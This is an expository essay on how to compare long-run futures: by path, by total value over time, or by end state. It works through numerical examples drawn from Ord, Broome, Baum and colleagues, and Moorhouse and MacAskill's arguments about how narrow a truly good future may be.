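# Judging Long-Run Futures by Their Path or by Their End State

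## States, paths and whole histories

Comparing long-run futures is a problem in ethics and in the theory of planning. People make decisions today about weapons, institutions, energy or the settlement of space that may shape human life for centuries or far longer, and in doing so they favour some futures over others. Yet nobody can say in detail which future would be best, because thinkers disagree about what makes a society good and cannot foresee what their descendants will know or want. Earlier confident answers have also aged badly. The philosopher William MacAskill, of the research organisation Forethought, observes in *Viatopia* (2026) that many of the ideal societies in philosophy and fiction, from Plato's *Republic* onwards, look dystopian to readers now.

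The problem contains two questions, one about value and one about aims. The first is whether the worth of a future lies in the state that humanity finally reaches, in the sum of good over the whole period, or in the path itself. The second is whether people who plan today should work towards an ideal end state, make the next available improvement, or head for an intermediate position from which their successors can find a good future. The question of value is about *final value*, the value something has for its own sake. On most views friendship has some final value, but a ladder has none because it is valuable only for where it leads.

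Whether value lies in the path or the end state does not settle what to aim for, though writers often merge the two questions because an answer about value seems to imply an aim. People who care only about the end state may have reason to aim for something else first. MacAskill gives the example of adventurers lost in the wilderness, who do not know where they should ultimately go but do know that higher ground would let them survey the terrain. Even if they care only about getting home, they have good reason to climb first, and the hilltop is an intermediate position in the sense above. People who value the path may also need a picture of the end state. Masons who value the shared work of building a cathedral over several generations at least as much as the building itself may still plan by an ideal, such as an architect's drawing of the finished church, because they could hardly coordinate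 their work without one.

*Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) gives a fuller example of how one theory of value can support different priorities, though the paper uses the example for another purpose. The theory counts all welfare equally whenever it occurs and holds that more of it is better. Someone who accepts it might adopt any of five priorities, depending on the facts. Reducing the risk of extinction comes first if only extinction could change humanity's long-run course. If the survivors of a lesser catastrophe would be unlikely to rebuild an advanced civilisation, preventing such catastrophes matters too, and may matter as much. Other facts would favour hastening new technology, or hastening the settlement of space, while making sure that either improves welfare. If nobody can affect the long run, or nobody understands the effects well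 enough to be guided by them, the priority is to improve welfare in the near term.

### What the terms mean

A *state* is the condition of a civilisation at one time. A *trajectory*, or path, is the sequence of its states over time. Baum and colleagues apply the word to the whole period in which human civilisation could continue to exist. They count as human any civilisation that traces back to the present human population, even if its members have evolved into another species or were engineered by humans. Otherwise, human civilisation would count as ending after a million years or so, when *Homo sapiens* had become something else.

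An *end state* is the lasting condition that a civilisation settles into before it ceases to exist. Baum and colleagues think it likely that human civilisation will eventually cease to exist, and they report that all stars should stop shining in about 10¹⁴ years and that proton decay should end matter in its current form in about 10³⁶ years. Judging futures by their literal last moment would therefore give them all the same score, so the end state has to be an earlier, lasting condition. A civilisation that kept rising and falling might never have one.

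A *whole history* is a trajectory evaluated as one object. Unlike a list of states, it includes how each condition came about. Two civilisations could have the same levels of health, freedom and knowledge at every moment and still have different histories, if one reached them because each generation built on the work of the last and the other because the climate happened to grow milder.

### Four histories in numbers

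To see how far the answers about value can diverge, we can divide the future into five equal periods, say a thousand years each, and give each period a number for how good things are during it. Zero means that the good and the bad in a period cancel out, or that there is neither. The numbers could measure happiness alone, or combine well-being with equality, knowledge, art or the variety of living things.

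| History | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 | Total | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 15 | 5 |
| Fall | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 15 | 1 |
| Steady | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 15 | 3 |
| Late | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 9 | 11 | 9 |

Someone who adds up the periods ranks Rise, Fall and Steady equally and Late last. Someone who looks only at the final level, treating the fifth period as the end state, ranks Late first, followed by Rise, Steady and Fall.

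Many people also feel that the total leaves something out for a reason unrelated to Late. In *The Shape of History*, Michal Masny asks readers to compare a history that moves from hardship through mixed fortune to flourishing with one that has the same three stages in reverse. Rise and Fall are a numerical version of his pair. Both contain the same periods, and we can even suppose that the same people live in both, with the same levels of well-being, only at different times. Many still have a strong intuition that the improving history is better. Masny calls this a puzzle, because it is also natural to think that two arrangements of the same goods must be equally good.

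Masny asks whether an upward course of history is better in itself than a downward one. That question is separate from whether history is actually improving, which many people doubt. He cites a 2016 YouGov survey in which 81 per cent of respondents in France and 65 per cent in the United States thought that the world was getting worse.

The ranking of the four histories depends on how much weight improvement gets. If improvement only breaks ties between equal totals, the order is Rise, Steady, Fall, Late, which matches neither of the earlier rankings. If it gets more weight, it can make up for a lower total. One simple rule scores each history by its total plus *w* times the change from the first period to the last, where *w* is the weight on improvement. Rise then scores 15 + 4*w*, Steady 15, Fall 15 − 4*w* and Late 11 + 9*w*. With *w* at 0.2, the order is still Rise, Steady, Fall, Late.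 Once *w* passes 0.8, Late overtakes Rise and comes first. A different rule, which counts upward steps, puts Rise ahead of Late by four to two. "Improvement is good" therefore covers several views, which give different rankings when a higher finish comes with a lower start.

Valuing improvement is different from valuing a high final level. The ranking at high values of *w* matches the ranking by final level only because of the four histories compared here. A civilisation that slipped from 8 to 6 would rank above Rise by final level but below it by improvement.

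The table does not show why the numbers rise. Masny thinks that improvement is typically but not always better than decline, depending on how the generations are connected. If he is right, the five numbers in Rise are not enough to evaluate it fully.

### Two ways of drawing a trajectory

Writers on the long-term future often use two kinds of picture, which suit different purposes. The philosopher Toby Ord describes both in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*. The first shows the condition of civilisation at a given time as a point in a space with dimensions such as technological capacity, ability to coordinate and wisdom, or insight into what is worth doing. As these attributes change, the point moves, and the line it traces is the trajectory. A society that gains powerful weapons without learning to cooperate moves far along the technology axis but hardly at all along the coordination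 axis. Ord credits this approach to the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Nick Beckstead. He also notes that two civilisations might trace the same line at different speeds, or linger at different points on it, and whoever draws the picture has to decide whether those count as one trajectory or two.

The other kind of picture plots one quantity against time, as the table does, so the shape of the line depends on which quantity is chosen. Baum and colleagues deliberately leave the vertical axis of their graphs unlabelled, describing it only as an unspecified aggregate measure of civilisation, because the right measure depends on ethics. Some theories use total quality of life, others use the average, and others give priority to the worst off, so the line for a growing but increasingly unequal population could rise on one graph and fall on another. The choice can also determine whether the value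 plotted is positive or negative. People killed an estimated 68 billion animals for food in 2012, and Baum and colleagues think it plausible that many farm animals suffer so much that, if their welfare counts, the world's present value is below zero.

Ord does label the axis. He plots value itself at each moment, so the area under the curve is the value of the whole future. This requires value to be *time-separable*, meaning that each moment can be assigned a value independently and the values then added up. The assumption makes the curve a powerful tool for comparing futures, but it also settles part of the dispute in advance. A sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so anyone who accepts Ord's curve has already agreed that Rise and Fall are equally good. The unlabelled graph does not commit its users to this, but for the same reason they cannot use it to judge which future is better.

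The line through a space of attributes bears more directly on the question of aim than the graph of value over time does. It shows where a civilisation stands and where it might go next, and Bostrom has used it to look for positions from which a good future can still be reached. The graph leaves out position, so it could show two civilisations at level 3 today even if one could still develop in any direction and the other could go no further.

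### Four types of trajectory

Baum and colleagues sort possible futures into four types. On a *status quo* trajectory, civilisation persists in broadly its present form. On a *catastrophe* trajectory, one or more events seriously harm it, up to the point of extinction. On a *technological transformation* trajectory, radical breakthroughs put civilisation on a fundamentally different course. Baum and colleagues give the examples of atomically precise manufacturing, biological enhancement of humans, and artificial intelligence that surpasses human abilities. On an *astronomical* trajectory, civilisation spreads beyond Earth. The types can overlap, since a new technology might cause a catastrophe or make space settlement possible.

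They judge the status quo unlikely to last. The Sun is growing hotter and larger, and will make Earth uninhabitable in a few hundred million to a few billion years. The record of mass extinctions and the present pace of technical and social change suggest that the status quo will end well before then. They concede that they may underestimate how durable the present order is, but suspect that people living inside it are at least as likely to overestimate it. The term is also loose. "The status quo" might mean the present state, the present trend or even the present change in the trend, and a trend that continues for long enough leads to a state quite unlike the present. Still, if they are roughly right, planners have least reason to expect a future shaped like Steady over the very long run, and the comparison that matters is between rising, collapsing and late-blooming futures.

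One of their sketches compares a civilisation whose size doubles in every unit of time, growing as 2ᵗ, with one that follows the same course *n* units later, growing as 2ᵗ⁻ⁿ. If growth continues without limit, or stops at a fixed date, the delayed civilisation stays smaller permanently. If both reach the same maximum size, the delayed one catches up. Someone who cares only about the end state can then ignore the delay, but someone who adds up value over time, and thinks value increases with size, still counts it as a loss.

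### Uncertainty about facts and about values

All this is harder because people do not know which actions lead to which futures. The standard term for this in the study of long-term policy is *deep uncertainty*. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes 2003), a study from the American research institute RAND, defines it as a condition in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, at least one of three things: which models describe the forces that will shape the future, what probabilities to attach to the unknown quantities in those models, and how to value the possible outcomes. Over the long term, all three tend to be unknown or disputed.

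The third item differs in kind from the other two. Bradley and Drechsler (2013), in *Types of uncertainty*, distinguish empirical uncertainty about the state of the world, which people usually measure with probabilities, from what they call ethical uncertainty, which arises when someone cannot assign precise values to consequences. Suppose that one policy leads to Steady for certain, while another leads to either Rise or Late, with unknown odds. Someone who goes by totals should never prefer the second policy, since it yields 15 at best and Steady also yields 15. Someone who goes by final levels should always prefer it, since it ends at 5 or 9 and Steady ends at 3. The odds don't matter to either person. A planner who hesitates between the policies is therefore uncertain about values, and better forecasts would not help.

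If Fall replaces Rise in the uncertain policy, a planner who goes by final levels must choose between a sure 3 and a gamble that ends at 1 under Fall or 9 under Late. If she weighs outcomes by their probability, she should take the gamble only when the chance of Late is above one in four. A better forecast could now change her decision, even though she has no doubt about what she values.

Lempert and colleagues ask which actions today fit people's long-term interests, rather than what the long-term future will bring. They look for strategies that do reasonably well across a very large number of plausible futures, without trying to remove deep uncertainty first. They describe the purpose of long-term policy analysis as choosing near-term actions that "shape options available to future generations", since people in the future will make their own decisions. They still have to judge how good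 each future is. In their trial of the method, on sustainable development, they scored every simulated future on four separate measures because the parties to that debate value different things.

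## Value as a total over time

The simplest way to judge a future is to add up the value in each period, as in the total column of the earlier table. Ord formalizes this in his chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad 2025), a collection on the view that improving the distant future is among today's main moral priorities. He writes *v*(*t*) for the value of humanity at time *t*, measured per year, with the present at *t* = 0. As in the table, value can mean happiness alone or a wider mix of goods. Humanity's future ends at time τ (tau). The value of the whole future, *V*, is the area under the curve of *v*(*t*) from 0 to τ, which equals the average value per year, v̄, multiplied by the duration: *V* = v̄τ.

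Suppose the present level is 1, the average 80 and the final level 101, and humanity lasts another million years, about the lifespan of a typical species. One curve that fits these invented numbers climbs in a straight line for 420,000 years and then stays at 101. The whole future is then worth 80 million, while the next century, at roughly the present level, is worth about 100. The future is worth 800,000 times as much because it has 10,000 times as many centuries, and they are on average 80 times as valuable. Ord thinks either factor could really be a billion or more.

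### Which views the sum excludes

Ord assumes that value is at least roughly quantitative, so that it makes sense to add it up, and time-separable, so that each contribution can be assigned to a particular time.

Many theories about how to weigh the number of people against their well-being satisfy both. These include adding up everyone's well-being, counting only the well-being above some threshold, and taking the average at each moment and adding those averages over time. But the framework excludes the view that the best future has the highest average well-being across everyone who ever lives. On that view, a generation living at level 5 improves history if the other generations live at 3 and worsens it if they live at 8, so it has no value of its own to plot on the curve. The framework also excludes the view that the order of events matters in itself, which the philosopher David Velleman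 defends for individual lives in *Well-Being and Time*.

The assumption that value is quantitative has critics too. *Incommensurability and intransitivity in longtermism*, a response to the published collection, objects that Ord needs a single scale for all futures. It appeals to the philosopher Ruth Chang's idea of parity. Two options are on a par if they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good. A future rich in freedom and another rich in knowledge might be on a par. Numbers can't represent this relation, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Ord asks only for rough quantities, so he can tolerate some imprecision. But if parity were common among the futures people actually have to choose between, the totals would often fail to settle the choice.

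Ord does not claim that value is the whole of morality. If there are rules that nobody may break, or freedoms that nobody may override, we have to account for them separately when deciding.

### Why Ord does not discount

Economists usually discount future costs and benefits, which means giving them less weight the later they occur. In the example, a discount rate of one per cent a year would cut the total value of the straight-line climb from 80 million to about 102, with nearly all of that coming from the first few centuries.

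Ord accepts some reasons for discounting money. People can invest it in the meantime, and an extra dollar does less for people who are richer, as later generations may be. These reasons don't apply to his curve, which already measures value rather than money. He rejects *pure time preference*, the practice of counting a benefit for less simply because it comes later. Experiments suggest that people are roughly indifferent to timing when they choose for others, including future generations, and he thinks there are strong moral reasons to treat people equally whenever they live. In *Separability of Lives*, the philosopher John Broome discusses a related conflict between discounting and the principle that overall good depends only on how good things are for individual people. If the same lives took place a century later, discounting would lower the total even though nobody's life would be worse.

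Risk looks like a better reason to discount, since humanity may not be around to enjoy a distant benefit. Ord prefers to account for this risk by comparing the probabilities of different curves. A fixed discount rate would treat the danger as constant and beyond anyone's control, but reducing it may be one of the main things people can do. Some economists also discount because a sum over an endless future can be infinite. Ord avoids this by giving every future a finite length, τ, and asking how the results change as τ grows. This doesn't completely remove the problem, because the expected duration is still infinite if the chance of surviving beyond time *t* falls only as fast as 1/*t*, even though every possible future ends.

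Ord acknowledges that, without discounting, comparisons between policies can depend on assumptions about effects thousands of years away, and that such assumptions are often unreliable. He answers that anyone who wants to study those effects cannot begin by discounting them until they are negligible.

### Four ways to change the curve

To evaluate any action exactly, we would need to know the whole shape of the future with and without it. Ord identifies four kinds of change whose value depends on only a few features of the curve.

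An *advancement* brings everything forward by a fixed amount of time. In the earlier example, Rise, the levels are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and an advancement of one period skips the period at level 1. If humanity still ends on the same date, and the next level would have been 6, the levels become 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and the total rises from 15 to 20. If the end also comes one period earlier, the levels are 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the total falls to 14. In general, an advancement removes a slice of time at the present level and, if the end date is fixed, adds a slice at the final level. The part of the curve in between moves earlier but keeps its area, so its shape doesn't affect the change in the total.

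A *speed-up* makes all later progress faster by a constant factor. With a speed-up of one per cent, a civilisation achieves in 100 years what would have taken 101, and in 1,000 years what would have taken 1,010. The curve keeps the same average level but covers less time. If the end date is fixed, humanity spends the remaining time at about the final level. In the example, a speed-up of 0.01 per cent frees about 100 of the million years. Spending them at 101 instead of the average of 80 adds about 2,100 to the total. If the end comes correspondingly earlier, humanity doesn't get those 100 years, and the total falls by about 8,000.

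A *gain* raises the level by a fixed amount for the rest of the future. Saving a species or a work of art might do this if its value is proportional to how long it lasts. An *enhancement* raises the level by a fixed proportion. Better health or moral understanding might do this if it improved every later life by the same percentage.

In the table, *d* is the length of an advancement in years, *s* is the speed-up factor, *g* is the size of a gain and *k* is the enhancement factor. The formulas for advancements and speed-ups are approximations for small changes.

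| Change | New curve | Added value, end date fixed | Added value, end date moves | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advancement | *v*(*t* + *d*) | (*v*(τ) − *v*(0)) × *d* | −*v*(0) × *d* | One year: +100 or −1 |
| Speed-up | *v*(*st*) | (*v*(τ) − v̄) × (1 − 1/*s*) × τ | −v̄ × (1 − 1/*s*) × τ | 0.01%: +2,100 or −8,000 |
| Gain | *v*(*t*) + *g* | *g* × τ | no change of end date | 0.001: +1,000 |
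| Enhancement | *k* × *v*(*t*) | (*k* − 1) × v̄ × τ | no change of end date | 0.01%: +8,000 |

The sizes in the last column are arbitrary, so the ranking of the rows means little by itself. The formulas are more informative because they show how the value of each change depends on the length and quality of the future. An advancement's value doesn't grow with the length of the future, even though the advancement lasts throughout it. If humanity lasted a billion years at the same levels, the gain would be worth a million and the enhancement eight million, but the one-year advancement would still be worth 100.

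The exception is if value grew exponentially right up to the end. Bringing the curve forward by a year would then raise value at every later moment by the same percentage, as an enhancement does. Ord doubts that value will grow like this over very long periods. If value depended on the resources humanity gained by spreading through space, physical limits suggest it would grow at most with the cube of time.

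On this account, every moment of the path counts in its own right. The final level can dominate the total, but only by lasting long enough. Rise and Fall still tie at 15, but their direction matters to anyone deciding what to do. If the end date is fixed and the same trend continues, advancing Rise by one period adds 5 to its total, while advancing Fall by one period loses 5, because it replaces a period at 5 with one at 0. Someone can therefore be indifferent between the two histories as wholes and still have reason to advance Rise and reason not to advance Fall.

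### When progress brings the end closer

Ord argues in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), published by Forethought, that advancing progress may bring the end of civilisation closer, depending on which of the two end-date columns applies. If the Sun or an asteroid will end human civilisation, faster development doesn't change the date. If civilisation will exhaust its resources, collapse under its own bureaucracy or destroy itself with a weapon it invents, advancing all progress by a year may also bring the end forward by a year. People then reach the good years sooner but have one year fewer. Ord compares this to skipping an early track on an album that keeps getting better.

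He objects that even a detailed record of how progress has improved lives cannot show whether it will also shorten humanity's future, though he does not conclude that progress is bad. He thinks economists have overlooked the problem because their models often assume that progress continues forever, so there is no last year to lose. Discounting also hides the problem by making a loss in the distant future look negligible.

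The worked example suggests that the risk of moving the end matters far more for a speed-up than for an advancement. A one-year advancement adds 100 if the end is fixed and loses only 1 if it moves, so it is worth making unless the chance that the end moves is above 99 per cent. A speed-up of 0.01 per cent adds 2,100 or loses 8,000, so it stops being worthwhile once that chance passes about 21 per cent. Using the same curve in both cases favours the advancement, because a civilisation that destroys itself with its own technology may well do so early, before reaching a level anywhere near 101.

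Several complications could change this result. Skipping a year might also skip that year's risk of catastrophe, which would favour an advancement. New technology might protect people from natural disasters, although Forethought's essay adds that natural extinction risks are small and that progress seems to have created larger ones. Progress is also uneven in practice. Advancing defensive technology or collective wisdom faster than dangerous technology could lengthen the future, but that is a reason to favour some kinds of progress over others. If advancing everything does harm while advancing some parts does good, advancing the other parts probably does more harm than advancing everything.

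MacAskill raises a different difficulty in the online discussion of Ord's chapter. The curve represents value as a flow, so a faster civilisation that ends earlier has less time to produce it. If value came from a fixed stock of resources instead, a speed-up that also brought the end forward would leave the total unchanged, because people would use the same stock in less time. Ord had called the change from flows to stocks a tweak to his framework, but concedes that it may be more than that.

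### Survival, duration and quality

Ord mainly aims to compare these changes with reducing *existential risk*, the risk of destroying humanity's long-term potential through extinction or some other irreversible disaster. He simplifies by assuming that the near-term risk occurs now and that the future after such a disaster has a value of about zero. If the chance of avoiding disaster rises from 80 to 81 per cent, it grows by a factor of 81/80, or 1.0125. Multiplying the value of the whole future by that factor adds 1,000,000 in the example.

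In ordinary expected value, one extra percentage point out of 80 million is worth 800,000. Ord's simplified figure differs because it leaves out the 80 per cent chance that there will be a long future. Including that chance would reduce the value of all the other changes by the same proportion, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

On either calculation, a one-year advancement with a fixed end date is worth as much as raising the chance of survival from 80 to 80.0001 per cent. Ord suggests that advancing all of civilisation by a year might take roughly a year's effort from everyone alive. He finds it much more plausible that a small group could reduce the risk by 0.0001 per cent, and guesses in the online discussion that people working on it have already done so. The formulas give no support for this guess about feasibility. MacAskill points out that some delays could be much longer. A catastrophe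 that sent civilisation back to pre-industrial technology might delay progress by thousands of years. In the example, preventing a delay of 5,000 years would add 500,000, as much as raising the chance of survival by half a percentage point.

MacAskill also thinks the idea of existential risk conflates two ways of improving the future, raising its average value and making it last longer. The equation *V* = v̄τ separates them. Raising the average from 80 to 81 for a million years adds 1,000,000, the same as Ord's figure for the extra percentage point of survival. But a longer future is an improvement only if the average is above zero. If later centuries contained more suffering than happiness, lengthening the future would lower the total, while reducing the suffering would still raise it. Ord accepts that vastly negative futures are a problem for his simplified treatment of survival, which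 assigns zero to everything after a disaster and would therefore leave out the worst part.

His summary of the published chapter, in *Summary thread Essays on Longtermism chapters*, keeps the four changes and the conclusion that it is hard for pure advancements to be as valuable as reducing existential risk.

### What would have happened anyway

The formulas for gains, enhancements and speed-ups assume that the improvement would never have happened otherwise. Ord considers this a serious challenge to many proposals. If one scientist had not made a discovery, another would usually have made it later, so the first scientist's contribution is only the benefit of having it in the meantime.

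The correction can be enormous. Suppose people would have introduced the 0.01 per cent enhancement in 1,000 years anyway. Introducing it now improves only those 1,000 years, when the level of value is close to 1, so it adds about 0.1 instead of 8,000. On the same assumption, the gain of 0.001 adds 1 instead of 1,000. A speed-up that would have come later anyway becomes an advancement. If people start the 0.01 per cent speed-up 10,000 years early, civilisation ends up about one year ahead, which is worth roughly 100 instead of 2,100 if the end date is fixed.

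History offers some evidence about which changes were bound to happen. Farming greatly accelerated human development, but it began independently in at least five parts of the world, so its inventors in any one place probably only made it happen sooner. The phonetic alphabet seems to have appeared only once, so it is a better candidate for a speed-up that might never have occurred. Extinction is the clearest case of a lasting change because nobody can reverse it, which is one of Ord's main reasons for prioritizing existential risk.

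MacAskill replies that later generations may fail to make an improvement because they do not want it. He imagines one society that pursues happiness and another that pursues the satisfaction of preferences. Even if the first produces more value, people in the second have no reason to switch unless they recognize this and care about it. An early change in a society's values could therefore last. Ord partly agrees, since he thinks an enhancement is most likely to be permanent where values become locked in. But he might classify the permanent dominance of a mistaken moral theory as an existential catastrophe, so he and MacAskill disagree more about what to call the loss than about how large it is.

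### Does a moment have a value of its own?

Everything so far depends on being able to value each moment independently of the others. Broome points out in *Population, separability, and discounting* that whether this is possible is a more basic question than whether to discount, since nobody can discount a year's value unless the year has one.

His main objection concerns the length of people's lives. Two imaginary worlds each have exactly two people alive at every moment, all equally well off. In one, each person lives for two years and is then replaced by a newcomer. In the other, each person lives for four. Both worlds contain the same well-being at every moment, so anyone who values each moment separately must judge them equally good. But most people think the world with longer lives is better.

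When value is the sum of well-being over all moments, a longer life adds value because the extra years contain well-being. But the total is the same if the person dies and someone new enjoys those years instead.

One can accept this result, a position Broome calls "separatism" in *The value of living longer*. He grants that it has some philosophical support. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that personal identity matters less than people suppose, and a more extreme version of his view would make it irrelevant whether two good years belong to one person or to two. A utilitarian who simply adds up all well-being is a separatist. Broome rejects separatism as implausible and prefers to value each person's life as a whole before combining those values.

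Another defence is to assign the value of a long life to particular dates. Iwao Hirose suggests subtracting, at the date of a person's death, the years she loses. Broome objects that this counts the same years twice, since the well-being in longer lives already adds to a world's value. He shows that the method can favour a world where people live two good years and then two miserable ones over one where they die after the two good years.

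A better repair sets a *neutral level*, the amount of lifetime well-being a life must exceed to make the world better. If the level is *n*, each person contributes her lifetime well-being minus *n*, and one can subtract *n* in the year she dies. Suppose that a year of life is worth 1 and *n* is also 1. In the world of two-year lives, one person dies each year on average, so the average yearly score is 2 − 1 = 1. In the world of four-year lives, one person dies every two years, so the average yearly score is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. The world of longer lives now scores higher, and the total is still a sum over time.

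Ord can adopt this repair, since he lists the theory behind it among those his framework can accommodate. It even fits Broome's own account of a single life. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Weighing Lives*, Broome concludes that a person's lifetime well-being is the sum of the values of her well-being at each time. But the repair changes what the curve means. A year in which many people die gets a lower score because of an entry that could just as well have gone in the year of their birth. The choice of date doesn't affect the total without discounting, but with discounting it can change which future comes out better, even though nobody's life is any different. The theory also implies that a life worth living can make the world worse if its total falls below *n*.

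The repair does not help with another of Broome's examples. In one world, some people live their whole lives at level 1 and others at level 2. In another, everyone lives at level 1 when young and at level 2 when old. Births and deaths happen at the same times in both worlds, and at every moment one person is at level 1 and one is at level 2. The sum over moments is therefore the same, even if it includes a penalty for inequality at each moment. But people have equal lives only in the second world, and anyone who thinks this makes it better has to compare lives across time to explain why.

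## The case for judging futures by where they end

We can rank futures by their end state without giving that state a special kind of value. If the end state lasts much longer than the path to it, it contains nearly all of the total good. People who add up the good in every period will then rank futures the same way as people who look only at the end.

The four histories show how soon this can happen. Suppose each stays at its final level for *N* periods after the fifth.

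| History | Total | *N* = 0 | *N* = 1 | *N* = 2 | *N* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late | 11 + 9*N* | 11 | 20 | 29 | 911 |
| Rise | 15 + 5*N* | 15 | 20 | 25 | 515 |
| Steady | 15 + 3*N* | 15 | 18 | 21 | 315 |
| Fall | 15 + *N* | 15 | 16 | 17 | 115 |

Late starts 4 behind Rise and gains 4 on it in each extra period, so their totals are equal after one. From the second extra period onwards, the histories' totals are in the same order as their final levels, and the gaps keep widening. Any difference in final levels, however small, eventually outweighs any finite difference along the way, but this can take a long time. A history that started 1,000 behind and gained only 0.1 per period would need 10,000 periods to catch up, or ten million years if each period lasts a thousand years.

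The argument therefore depends on the end state lasting. Suppose each period counts for a fixed fraction of the one before, either because people discount the future or because a catastrophe may end civilisation first. Then, even if the final levels would otherwise continue for ever, Late beats Rise only if that fraction is above about 75 per cent. If each period is a thousand years, the discount rate or the risk of destruction can be no more than about 0.03 per cent a year. Someone who shares Ord's objections to discounting can ignore the discount rate, but must still account for the risk of catastrophe.

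The same arithmetic can also require great sacrifices. Suppose that people in Rise could lift the level after the fifth period from 5 to 5.1, but only if everyone in the first five periods lived at zero. They would lose 15 and gain 0.1 in each later period, so the total gain would equal the loss after 150 further periods. Anyone who adds up value across periods must approve of the sacrifice if the future is longer than that, while anyone who gives final value to the end state alone must approve of it however short the future is.

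### How far a good future can fall short

Judging futures by where they end matters most if the lasting conditions humanity could reach differ greatly in value. If nearly all of them were about equally good, people could focus on survival alone. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, argue that the differences are enormous. They assess whole futures rather than end states, but for a very long future the two assessments are nearly the same. In *Better Futures*, the series that includes the essay, MacAskill (2025) sets aside whether a great future must also come about through a just or legitimate process.

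Moorhouse and MacAskill use gambles to assign numerical values to futures. Extinction has a value of 0, and a *best feasible future*, which is what humanity would achieve if things went exceptionally well, at the 99.99th percentile of the possibilities, has a value of 1. A future has a value of 0.3 if getting it for certain is exactly as good as a 30 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 70 per cent chance of extinction. One future is more than twice as good as another if a 50–50 gamble between it and near-term extinction is better than getting the other for certain. A future worth at least 0.9 is near-best, and they call one worth at least 0.5 "mostly great".

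The method works only for moral views that can consistently rank every pair of gambles, so it leaves out anyone who thinks some futures are on a par. It also measures how good a gamble is, which is different from whether anyone may take it. A person could hope for the 50–50 gamble and still think it very wrong to impose such a risk on everybody else.

Under this definition, the claim that most good futures fall far short is bold. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a *common-sense utopia*, in which a hundred billion people at a time live wonderfully happy lives, on Earth or beyond it. They are free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. People settle conflicts by bargaining instead of war, nature has recovered, and animals suffer very little. If this future is worth less than 0.5, a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction would be better. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit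 that this isn't intuitively obvious, but conclude that it is true on most plausible views.

One reason is that a society can have a grave moral flaw without noticing. Most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies with some combination of slavery, the subjection of women and cruel punishment, and often even the victims did not see these as wrong. On most moral views, something is also badly wrong with the present world, though the views differ on what it is. A cosmopolitan points to the millions of children who die each year from easily preventable diseases, an environmentalist to the loss of species, and a religious believer to the spread of unbelief.

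Happiness and freedom would not remove every such flaw. The common-sense utopia might have too few inhabitants, since a galaxy of flourishing lives could be worth billions of times as much as one solar system of them. People rarely feel the absence of those who were never born. The inhabitants might also pursue the wrong kind of well-being. A world of friendship, art and achievement could waste resources that might have supported far more bliss if only conscious experience matters, while a world of beings in permanent bliss could miss nearly everything of value if knowledge and friendship matter in themselves. Often no choice is safe. For example, some environmentalists would regard settling other stars as a catastrophe, while others would regard leaving them empty as one.

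### Value as a product

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that a single flaw can do so much damage because the goods that make up a good future multiply rather than add. Suppose happiness, freedom and diversity are each scored from 0 to 1. A society that scores 0.7 on all three has an average of 0.7 and a product of 0.343. A society of happy, free and nearly identical people might score 1, 1 and 0.1. Its average is also 0.7, but its product is only 0.1. Only more diversity could improve it, and raising that score to 0.2 would double its value. The standard gets harder to meet as the number of factors grows. A society that scored 0.9 on each of seven factors would have a product of about 0.48, so it would not be mostly great even though it did well on every factor.

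In their own version of the model, each factor takes an independent random value between 0 and 1. With five factors, each factor still averages 0.5, but their product averages only about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile scores 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile, which they treat as the best feasible, scores 0.48. Only about 1.5 per cent of futures reach half of that.

Most of this result comes from the decision to multiply. If the model adds the same five random factors instead, about 70 per cent of futures reach half the value of the 99.9th percentile. Multiplication is plausible for some goods, since a long life adds little if it is joyless, but a shortage of art might only subtract something from an otherwise excellent world. The model also assumes that the factors are independent. A society wise enough to get one difficult moral question right may well get others right, and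 great futures would then be more common than in the model. The model explains how good futures could fall far short of the best ones, but it is weak evidence that they do.

### Which moral views make the target narrow

Moorhouse and MacAskill also try a more systematic approach. They call a moral view *fussy* if, by its standards, mostly great futures would be very unlikely, say less than one per cent, if people made no more deliberate effort to bring about the best outcomes than they do today. They call a view *easygoing* to the extent that such futures would be common.

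On views that put no upper limit on value, the best achievable outcome typically grows in proportion to the resources available. There are about 20 billion galaxies within humanity's reach, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value. On these views, value probably also depends heavily on how people use the resources. If a few uses produce far more value than the rest, as a few books account for most sales, then a civilisation that chooses merely good uses loses most of the value. The evidence for such a skewed distribution is thin. It includes a survey in which more than half the respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

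The natural objection is that value has a ceiling, so beyond a certain point more of a good thing hardly matters. A pleasant future might then already be close to the best. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that this works only if the ceiling applies to the difference that humanity makes and is low enough for humanity to approach it. If the ceiling applies instead to the value of the whole universe, which probably contains vast numbers of other civilisations, then humanity's contribution is tiny. A small enough stretch of any smooth curve is nearly straight, so in practice value would still grow in proportion to resources.

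Even then, much depends on how good and bad things combine. Suppose that *x* units of good have a value of *x*/(*x* + 1), which can approach 1 but never reach it, and that *x* units of bad have the same value with a minus sign. One future has 10 units of good and 1 of bad, and another has 5 units of good and none of bad. If the formula is applied to good and bad separately, the first future is worth 0.91 − 0.5 = 0.41. If the bad is subtracted from the good first, 9 units of good remain, worth 0.9. The second future is worth 0.83 either way, so it is better than the first under the separate method and worse under the joint one.

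The separate method leads back to fussiness. If one star system of happy people is already halfway to the ceiling, then one star system of misery is halfway to an equally distant floor. A civilisation with one such miserable system could not score above 0.5, even if it filled all the other reachable star systems with flourishing. The joint method avoids this and counts the common-sense utopia as a success. But it implies that a future with a million galaxies of misery and a million galaxies of happiness that balance out would become mostly great if people added one pleasant solar system. It can also favour extinction if the value of bad futures has no floor and even a small chance of a terrible future outweighs everything good.

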